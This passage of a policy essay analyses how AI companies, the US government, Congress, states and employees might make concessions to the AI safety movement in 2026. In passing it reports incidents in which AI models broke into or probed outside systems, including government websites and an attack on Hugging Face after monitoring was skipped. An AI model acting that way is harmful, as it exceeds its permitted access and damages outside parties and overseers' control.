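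Sacks's challenge has some force. If OpenAI and Anthropic are well ahead of everybody else, they could slow down by as much as their lead without being overtaken, and they would need far less assurance than the full group of companies. But he had spent the day drawing attention to the argument that slowing down would let China catch up. He was daring the companies to do something he apparently thought would harm the country, and he could criticize them whether or not they slowed down. His test also doesn't distinguish an insincere company from a sincere one that distrusts its rivals.

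A fairer version would have each company name a step it could take even if its rivals did not, and state publicly which rivals would have to join it before it took the next one. Staff could judge better than outsiders whether the answer was honest, since they know more about how much a delay would hurt the company.

### Antitrust law

In his challenge, Sacks also ignored a legal problem. Each company may slow down on its own, but an agreement to slow down together could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly may be denying customers the benefits of competition.

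Amodei recognized this in his essay, writing that government mediation would help and that companies would need a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman replied that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or for legislation. The day after that, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

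On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." Their evidence comes from executives' statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They argue that the request for a waiver is a sign that the companies knew the legal risk, and that going ahead without one proves intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

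The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages on behalf of a larger class of consumers. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or any agency for regulation. The court does not appear to have ruled on the case as of early December 2026. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, since executives can publicly support the same idea without agreeing to do anything.

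Even a weak lawsuit can discourage coordination. If legal risk raises the cost of restraint when rivals match it from 3 to 6, the company needs a two-thirds chance of being matched instead of one half. If legal risk raises that cost to 9, the company will not concede even if it is certain that its rivals will follow. Antitrust law lets companies restrain themselves alone, when restraint costs them most, but may penalize an agreement that would lower the cost enough for them to accept it.

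This is awkward for activists who ask for conditional commitments. When a chief executive publicly promises to slow down if three named competitors do the same, a plaintiff could describe the promise as an offer to those competitors. The companies can reduce this risk by directing the promise at the government instead, for example by supporting a law that would require all of them to slow down under the same circumstances. They would then slow down because the law required it rather than because they had agreed to do so among themselves.

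The companies talked without a waiver, so the lack of one is a poor excuse for doing nothing. Discussing test methods or warning one another about dangerous behavior in their models is easier to defend legally than agreeing on how fast to train new ones. The legal obstacle is therefore greatest for demands for slower training or a halt, which are also where companies most need assurance about their rivals.

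## Can governments concede when AI is a national security matter?

Unlike an AI company, a national government can impose the same limits on every developer in the country at once. No developer would then lose ground to a domestic rival, so the race pressure on a government comes from abroad. For the United States, it comes mainly from China, and American officials often treat the competition as a matter of national security. Treating it that way can change who makes decisions about AI, how much the public learns about those decisions and how risky it is to criticize them.

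### How an issue becomes a security matter

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998), in *Security*, gave the standard account of this process, which they call securitization. Someone, usually an official, declares that a foreign army, a disease or a rival's technology threatens the survival of the state or of something else that people value. This attempt at securitization succeeds only if an audience, such as legislators or the public, accepts the claim widely enough for officials to defend exceptional measures that people would otherwise reject, including secrecy, conscription and limits on rights. Officials need not have taken those measures yet.

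Treating AI as a national security matter can protect officials from protest. When decisions are secret, campaigners cannot object to a safety threshold they have never seen, and moderates cannot tell whether officials have kept a promise. Security agencies also involve fewer people in decisions. This may make a government more able to concede, because a president who can act by order does not need a majority in the Senate. But a smaller process also removes the hearings and comment periods through which moderates usually reach officials.

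Officials can also accuse their critics of helping a rival. In the invented example used earlier, radical pressure made a deal with moderates better than refusal by 3 units. If voters would punish an official by more than 3 units for seeming to help China, the official will refuse the deal. The accusation also makes repression less risky for officials, because fewer people will defend a movement they see as disloyal.

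Court rulings, votes and classification orders are better evidence of securitization than a government's refusal to concede, which does not by itself show that an audience has accepted AI as a security threat.

### The race with China

When the Trump administration launched its AI Action Plan in July 2025, the president said of the AI race that "America is going to win it," CIO Dive reported. In June 2026 he signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Its aims included protecting critical infrastructure and keeping the United States the global leader in AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

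The order moved part of AI policy out of public view. It directed several agencies to develop a classified process for assessing advanced models (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). In August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies at the White House and produced a voluntary framework for frontier models. The government did not publish the framework (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

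It makes sense to keep some tests secret, since publishing a test of whether a model can break into a power grid might help an attacker. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests are demanding or what happens to a model that fails.

Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, has described AI development as an economic and ideological race with China. How much a concession would help China catch up depends on the demand. A halt would shrink the American lead every day it lasted. A rule that gave officials access to each model 45 days before its release might delay that release by 45 days, but the delay would not grow, because the company could train its next model in the meantime. Some safety measures, such as better defenses against the theft of model weights, would protect the lead.

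The US government treats AI as only partly a national security matter. Intelligence officials control some of the testing, but Congress debates AI in public and judges review what the government does. Trump's attacks on critics in September had more to do with party politics than with China. He called warnings about AI safety a "hoax." *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he also blamed "Radical Left Dumocrats" for public concern about AI risk and data centers.

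### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The security argument has affected an AI company most directly in a dispute over military use. Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a chronology based on a court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

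Hegseth issued designations against Anthropic under two laws, and judges have reached opposite conclusions about them. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation.

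The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not because of Anthropic's support for regulation. The majority held that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). This is close to what Buzan and colleagues describe, because judges who accept that a question belongs to security officials have less reason to examine the answer. Lin did examine the government's answer, so the government had convinced only one of its two judicial audiences.

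By mid-October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

The dispute makes conceding riskier for AI companies. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Another company considering limits on military use, perhaps at the request of campaigners or its own staff, now has to allow for a similar punishment. The risk is smaller for demands such as outside testing, which do not stop the Pentagon from using a model as it likes. The dispute is not an example of a radical flank effect, because the government applied the pressure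 and no protest movement was bargaining with it.

Nor did the designation make Anthropic untouchable. Four days after the appeals court ruled, Amodei had lunch with Trump at the White House.

### The White House Accord

At that meeting, on September 29, 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence," and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use the term. The executives were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Elon Musk of xAI, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

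The text fills about a page. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of it. On the scale for concessions set out earlier, its clauses rank as follows:

| Subject | What the companies agreed to | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking other systems | Revocable promise |
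| Internal checks | Have a team confirm that the controls work | Revocable promise |
| Outside assessment | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator | Revocable promise, or a verifiable practice if the findings become public |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive the reports | Revocable promise, though outsiders can check that the committee exists |
| Standards | Meet regularly to agree on best practices | Revocable promise |
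| Legislation | Only that it "may make sense" to codify these steps over time | Statement |

Trump called the Accord "morally binding," but it contains no penalties. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. The Accord also doesn't change antitrust law, so the companies' regular meetings carry some of the legal risk that Amodei had hoped a waiver would remove.

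All the specific promises came from the companies. The government, whose main advantage over them is that it can make binding rules, promised nothing beyond the remark about legislation. When a reporter asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." The signers also disagreed about what they had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start," while David Sacks, whom Basu describes as a Trump adviser, credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.

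Earlier the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had tried to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), frontier developers would have to write safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

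Warner asked for unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz objected. He said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, that he would prefer a role for independent judges, and that federal standards must deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. His objection is little evidence of how a majority would have voted. But it does show that race pressure was only one of the obstacles, since Cruz could have made these complaints even if China had no AI industry.

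### A divided Congress

Members of Congress had been looking for a response since early September, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. Dozens of them called for urgent action, most of them Democrats. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, found that congressional leaders showed little urgency, and the House was due to meet for only four more days before the election. The main federal proposals of the autumn differed widely:

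| Proposal | Main terms | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | They announced it in September |
| Senate negotiators' draft | A duty of care for AI companies, power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws | Talks had stalled by September 29 |
| Warner's bill | A safety board with enforceable standards and early access to models | Cruz blocked its quick passage |
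| Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | A "kill switch" that people can operate in AI systems | They introduced it in the House |
| Anthropic's draft | Power to block a model only after showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and an override of some state laws | Politico published it on October 16 |

Democrats and Republicans did not divide neatly on the issue. Moran, the Republican who sponsored the kill-switch bill with Lieu, also wrote that "we need AI to flourish." In mid-September, Republican Senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to pass an AI Emergency Button Act, which also failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The draft that came out of the broader bipartisan negotiations, described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), was stricter than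 anything in the Accord. But by the end of the month it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

Elites in Congress were divided and had little capacity to pass legislation. Some legislators in both parties wanted to act, but those who controlled the Senate floor and the relevant committee did not agree on what to pass.

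The Sanders and Casar proposal is a radical demand made by insiders through lawful means. It might make Warner's bill look modest, but it could hardly frighten opponents into accepting that bill, because a pause had no realistic chance of passing a Republican Congress. One senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously to Axios about the researcher's warning, said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker still supported a new committee on AI, partly to avoid spending staff time on the subject. A legislator can thus dislike the radicals and still grant a small procedural concession, though we don't know that the warning led to this one.

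Anthropic's draft bill shows the opposite danger, that legislators who feel pressure to act may accept the mildest proposal with a safety label on it. Anthropic, which is both a target of the movement and an advocate of regulation, was offering Congress a milder bill, under which outside evaluators would need no license. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. To counter this danger, moderates need to have a specific bill of their own ready.

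The Democrats won the midterm elections on November 3. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors worried about whether the result would slow data center construction. Many Democrats had already said they would take up AI in 2027 if they won a majority. A new majority can hold hearings and demand documents without the president's consent. But if he vetoes a bill, two-thirds of both chambers must vote to override him, which would take many Republican votes. The election therefore did more to improve the movement's access to Congress than to increase Congress's ability to make concessions.

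### The states

States have already made concessions on AI safety that Congress has not. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue will need similar frameworks, will have to report incidents within 72 hours, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

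These are binding rules, the firmest grade on the scale. Governors and state legislators do not run intelligence agencies or negotiate with Beijing, so they have fewer chances to move AI into secret proceedings. In September California also passed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors, which could make outside assessments more trustworthy than those in the Accord. This openness extends to at least one Republican-governed state. Lau and colleagues report that Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

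State laws can also make companies more willing to accept federal ones. In June OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism," in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A company facing differing state laws saves money if one national law replaces them. Moderates can use the companies' interest in a single law to bargain for a strong federal standard. But a weak federal law that overrides the states would leave moderates with less than they already have, even though newspapers might report it as a major victory for them.

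The European Union divides these responsibilities differently. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, and lets the European Commission fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act excludes systems that are only for military, defense or national security purposes, which remain the responsibility of member states. Constantin argues that the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic could not have happened the same way in Europe. Campaigners there can press a civilian regulator about commercial models without confronting a defense ministry, though the act gives them little help against military uses. Europe has fewer frontier AI companies to lose, so its rules are weak evidence of what the government of a country leading the AI race would accept.

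### Loss of control as a security threat

Treating AI as a national security matter does not necessarily favor racing. If officials came to believe that an uncontrolled AI system could threaten the survival of their own state, national security would also justify restrictions on AI companies. China winning the race would no longer be the only threat, and a president could impose safeguards without appearing weak.

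Some officials have begun to argue this way. In September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley called on national security grounds for mandatory testing of models before release, after AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems, including government websites. A security official can accept an argument based on such incidents more easily than one based on a prediction about extinction, because protecting government computers from intruders is already that official's job.

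The diplomacy of autumn 2026 is the best evidence that rival governments can see losing control of AI as a shared danger. After Trump and President Xi Jinping held a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control."

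Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. The White House did put a narrower understanding in writing in November 2024, when President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

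The talks weaken the claim that a government racing with China cannot discuss restraint with it. But they produced no commitment to slow down, and no published terms that limit training or allow inspection of AI companies. Human control over weapons is a much easier concession than slower development, since neither army wants weapons it can't control. The incident channel could still help if each side used it to learn how often the other's systems fail. A government that knows its rival is having the same trouble has less reason to think it will fall behind by being cautious.

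However, safety advocates who use the language of national security risk persuading officials to hand the problem to the agencies that already run classified tests. Those agencies could stop a dangerous model faster than Congress could pass a law. They could also approve one in secret, and moderates without security clearances could not find out which had happened.

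## Employees of AI companies as an internal channel for concessions

Employees of AI companies see failed tests and rushed releases that their employers may hide and governments may classify. They also do the work that campaigners want to slow, and a company can't replace a team of experienced researchers as quickly as it can remove protesters from its lobby.

*Social Activism in and Around Organizations* (Briscoe and Gupta, 2016), a review of earlier research, classifies activists by their relationship with the organization they target. Insiders, such as employees, know who makes the decisions and which arguments will persuade them. But they depend on the organization for their pay and careers, so disruptive tactics are riskier for them. Outsiders are freer to disrupt but know less about the organization. The review also distinguishes activism's effects on its target from its effects on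 other organizations, which often matter more to activists who want to change a whole industry.

Few people know how to train a leading AI model, and those who do can take their skills to a rival. A company that refuses a safety demand may therefore lose researchers to one that grants it, at least if granting it doesn't threaten the second company's position in the race. In this way competition, which usually discourages safety concessions, can encourage them. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had moved there from OpenAI partly because of Anthropic's reputation for taking safety seriously, according to Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*.

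Staff can pressure managers by threatening to leave or stop work. They can also act as moderate partners by agreeing on terms with managers, or as witnesses by telling outsiders what a company is doing.

### Staff pressure at Google and OpenAI

In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The staff won a change at their own company, but other contractors continued Maven. Google dropped the promise about weapons in February 2025, so the principles count as a revocable promise on the scale for concessions.

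Staff pressure was even stronger at OpenAI in November 2023. The board fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to join Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The threat was credible because almost the whole workforce could leave together for a well-funded company. But the employees used it to restore a chief executive rather than to make the company more careful. They also had a financial stake in the outcome, since the crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

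TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that in early 2026 nearly a thousand employees of the two competing companies jointly asked their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its restrictions, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The letter was titled "We Will Not Be Divided," which suits the situation because one company's refusal achieves little if another accepts the work. But signing a letter requires much less sacrifice than resigning, so managers had less reason to fear the letter than the threat to resign in November 2023.

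### Employees as witnesses

Employees with no bargaining power of their own can still help outsiders. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements never to criticize the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Within days Altman apologized, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements. The demand was specific, and the company could meet it alone without giving rivals an advantage.

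The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. They asked companies to allow criticism, set up anonymous channels for reporting risks, and protect people who went public after other channels had failed. California's SB 53 later made some of these requests law, by protecting some whistleblowers and requiring large developers to provide an anonymous channel.

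Executives don't have to act on the warnings that employees send them. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

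The Times had seen the messages, so the account doesn't rest only on the employees' memories. Basu notes that the account appeared on September 29, during Altman's keynote speech at an OpenAI event. According to a Chinese summary of the investigation, Yang (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a spokesman replied that OpenAI took every safety report seriously and had slowed some of its AI development, but recognized that it had to improve faster.

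This case helps to distinguish the conditions for a concession. The executives had the power to improve monitoring, and the people asking for it were colleagues with a modest request. But refusing seems to have had no consequences that the executives considered worse than missing a release date. After the attack, the consequences of continuing as before became much worse, and OpenAI paused some training. The pressure came from an accident rather than from radicals, so the case supports the idea that moderates need pressure behind them but is not an example of a radical flank effect.

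Former employees can speak more freely, and some know a great deal. David Robinson, who left OpenAI after more than three years, published a critical essay in The Atlantic on October 3. According to the Chinese news report *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (新京报, 2026), he had helped draft the company's framework for handling risks and overseen safety reports for 12 frontier model releases. He wrote that OpenAI hurried from one launch to the next without the caution he thought necessary, and called for layered protections like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

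### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The most widely read warning came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent much less time at the company he was leaving. On September 8, 2026, he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was also leaving the industry.

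In the posts that Calcalist quotes, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to get there first. He argued that such a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack." He thought that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American companies to agree on pacing, but that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities." He urged researchers to consider calling for different conditions instead of carrying on because "it's happening anyway."

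The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) puts the first post at 169 million views by September 13, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's announcement when he left OpenAI over safety in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic in February 2026. The audience included legislators, one of whom called for a special session of Congress on AI, as Solender reported.

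Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees there receive no equity until they have stayed for six. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him saying he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation." Giving up the shares makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would force it to cut corners later. His posts are therefore better evidence of what people at the company believed than of anything it had done wrong.

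Several people who still worked for the companies supported him:

- Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.
- Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported.
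- Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called the account "broadly accurate," according to paddo.
- Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution."

paddo thinks these replies explain why the posts spread so much further than earlier resignations. They did make the warning more credible, but the recent hacking incidents had also made people more receptive to it. Nor was the publicity spontaneous, since the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post. The preparation doesn't make his colleagues' statements any less informative.

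Dario Amodei did not dispute the warning either. "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," he told CNN on September 13. In a television interview published the same day, he said the industry had lied about AI's risks for too long, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. But they disagreed about the remedy. Amodei's September 12 essay called for pacing, not a temporary ban.

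Amodei's agreement with Coxon looks like a case of a radical demand making a milder one easier to grant, and the heads of other AI companies also endorsed a slower pace within days. But Amodei had already signed a public statement about pacing in July, so his agreement is weak evidence that the resignation changed his mind.

### Can staff negotiate for the safety movement?

The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. It had more than 1,200 signers a day after publication (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and more than 1,300 by early September. The statement did not ask any company to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers wanted to prepare for future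 coordination rather than change the pace now.

Employees meet several of the requirements for a moderate partner. Managers talk to them every day without embarrassment, and employees can judge which requests are feasible. If they say a new safety process works, legislators and journalists may believe them more readily than a press release.

However, the statement doesn't show that staff had won anything from their employers. Its signers included Amodei, Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, who are among the people a staff campaign would have to persuade. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Managers could have granted such a request, but the statement asked only the government to act, so a company could support it without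 giving up anything.

An open letter also creates no organization that can agree to terms. If Anthropic had offered outside evaluators in return for an end to public resignations, nobody could have accepted on behalf of the staff. A recognized union could negotiate for its members, because it has elected representatives and can call off a strike. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 Google DeepMind employees in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly over military uses of their work. But a union's members may care more about pay or military contracts than about the pace of research, and the union would have no authority over protesters outside the company.

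Managers may also find employees easy to deal with because they share the same assumptions. If employees believe the world is safer when their company leads, they may press for better tests but oppose anything that lets a rival catch up. Outside campaigners who want a halt would have little reason to accept these employees as their representatives.

### Equity, visas and replacements

Equity gives employees power when they want what investors want, but it makes them cautious when they don't, because a slowdown could reduce the value of shares they have spent years earning. Mills notes that, unlike Coxon, most other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their shares. Managers can expect many worried employees to stay at least until their equity is secure.

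Visas give some researchers an even stronger reason to stay quiet, because a worker on an H-1B visa who loses a job generally has 60 days to find a new sponsor. About two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated elsewhere, according to figures cited in the forum post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* Some have since become citizens or permanent residents. Immigration policy could also affect the companies. Fortune reported in October that Anthropic listed it as a risk in the filing for its stock market listing.

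People who resign lose access to meetings and documents, and can no longer object to decisions from inside the company. If the most worried employees leave first, those who remain will be more willing to continue the work. Leaving can even intensify the race, as when Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021 and built one of its strongest competitors, which OpenAI then had to keep up with.

The companies may soon need fewer researchers. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with Claude Code, its own coding tool. In a hypothetical company where people do 80% of the research and AI does the rest, output would fall by 24% if 30% of the researchers stopped work. If people did only 20%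 of the research, it would fall by 6%.

The calculation assumes that the remaining work can continue without the people who left. If a few employees choose the experiments and check the results, automation could increase their bargaining power for a time, because everything else would have to wait for them. But that power would belong to a small group, probably senior and well paid, and it would disappear once AI could do those jobs too.

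### A pledge to stop work together

A researcher who stops work alone risks a career and barely slows the company. The author of *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests a conditional pledge to solve this problem. The proposal was partly inspired by synthetic biologists who agreed not to create mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. It would work like this:

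1. Organizers survey employees of frontier AI companies about which version of the pledge they would sign, if any, and what would stop them.
2. If enough people are interested, the organizers build a secure website. Researchers sign with their real names and prove where they work, but the site keeps their names confidential.
3. The site publishes the number of signers at each company, labeling the companies A, B, C and so on.
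4. Once at least *N* employees at every company on the list have signed, the site publishes their names and the pledge takes effect.
5. The signers stop work on improving AI capabilities for at least *K* months. They could take leave, walk out or work only on safety.

The post leaves *N* and *K* open. Its provisional list of companies is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

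The pledge lets individual researchers make the kind of conditional commitment that activists want from chief executives, probably with less antitrust risk than an agreement between competing companies. American law gives workers considerable protection from antitrust claims when they organize over their conditions of employment, but a court might not consider the pace of AI research one of those conditions.

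Requiring enough signers at every company makes the pledge fairer but harder to trigger. If each of the seven companies independently had an 80% chance of getting the required *N* signers, all seven would succeed about 21% of the time. Chinese researchers could face penalties worse than losing a job. Dropping the two Chinese companies would raise the chance to about 33%, but some Western researchers might then refuse to sign. A commenter on the post estimated that less trustworthy companies were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long stoppage would need xAI's researchers to join as well.

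*N* is also hard to choose. Fifty signers per company might be achievable, but their absence would hardly slow a company with thousands of employees. The absence of five hundred would have more effect, but far fewer companies would reach that number. Hiding the companies' names protects signers but prevents organizers from showing the public which workforce is delaying the others.

The author admits having no way to verify employment without some risk that an employer finds out. A leak before the pledge took effect would expose researchers to dismissal without the safety of acting together. Even after the pledge took effect, nothing would force them to stop work. Publishing their names would put some pressure on them, but a researcher facing the loss of a visa might still break the promise.

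The author expects the tallies to be useful even if the pledge never takes effect, because a promise to stop work is stronger evidence of concern than a signature on an open letter. The author also argues that a low count would help the case for regulation by showing that researchers won't restrain the industry themselves. But executives could cite the same count as evidence that most of their staff were content to carry on.

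## Which AI safety organizations could act as the moderate partner

A company or government that wanted to settle with the AI safety movement would need an organization that could sign an agreement on the movement's behalf. Worried employees can push their managers, but nobody can sign for them. Most of the candidate organizations exist to campaign, do research or test models, and have never bargained for anyone.

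### The groups by demands and tactics

| | Halt, pause or ban | Narrower safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Radical tactics** | Stop AI, the hunger strikers | No prominent group |
| **Conventional campaigning** | PauseAI, ControlAI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Future of Life Institute | Encode, Center for AI Safety |
| **Testing models** | None | METR, Apollo Research, government testing institutes |

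Stop AI is the most radical of the protest groups, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. In February 2025 police arrested three of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Police made more arrests at a protest at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on November 19, 2026, the day the company went public (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). AI researchers took part in that protest, according to *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026).

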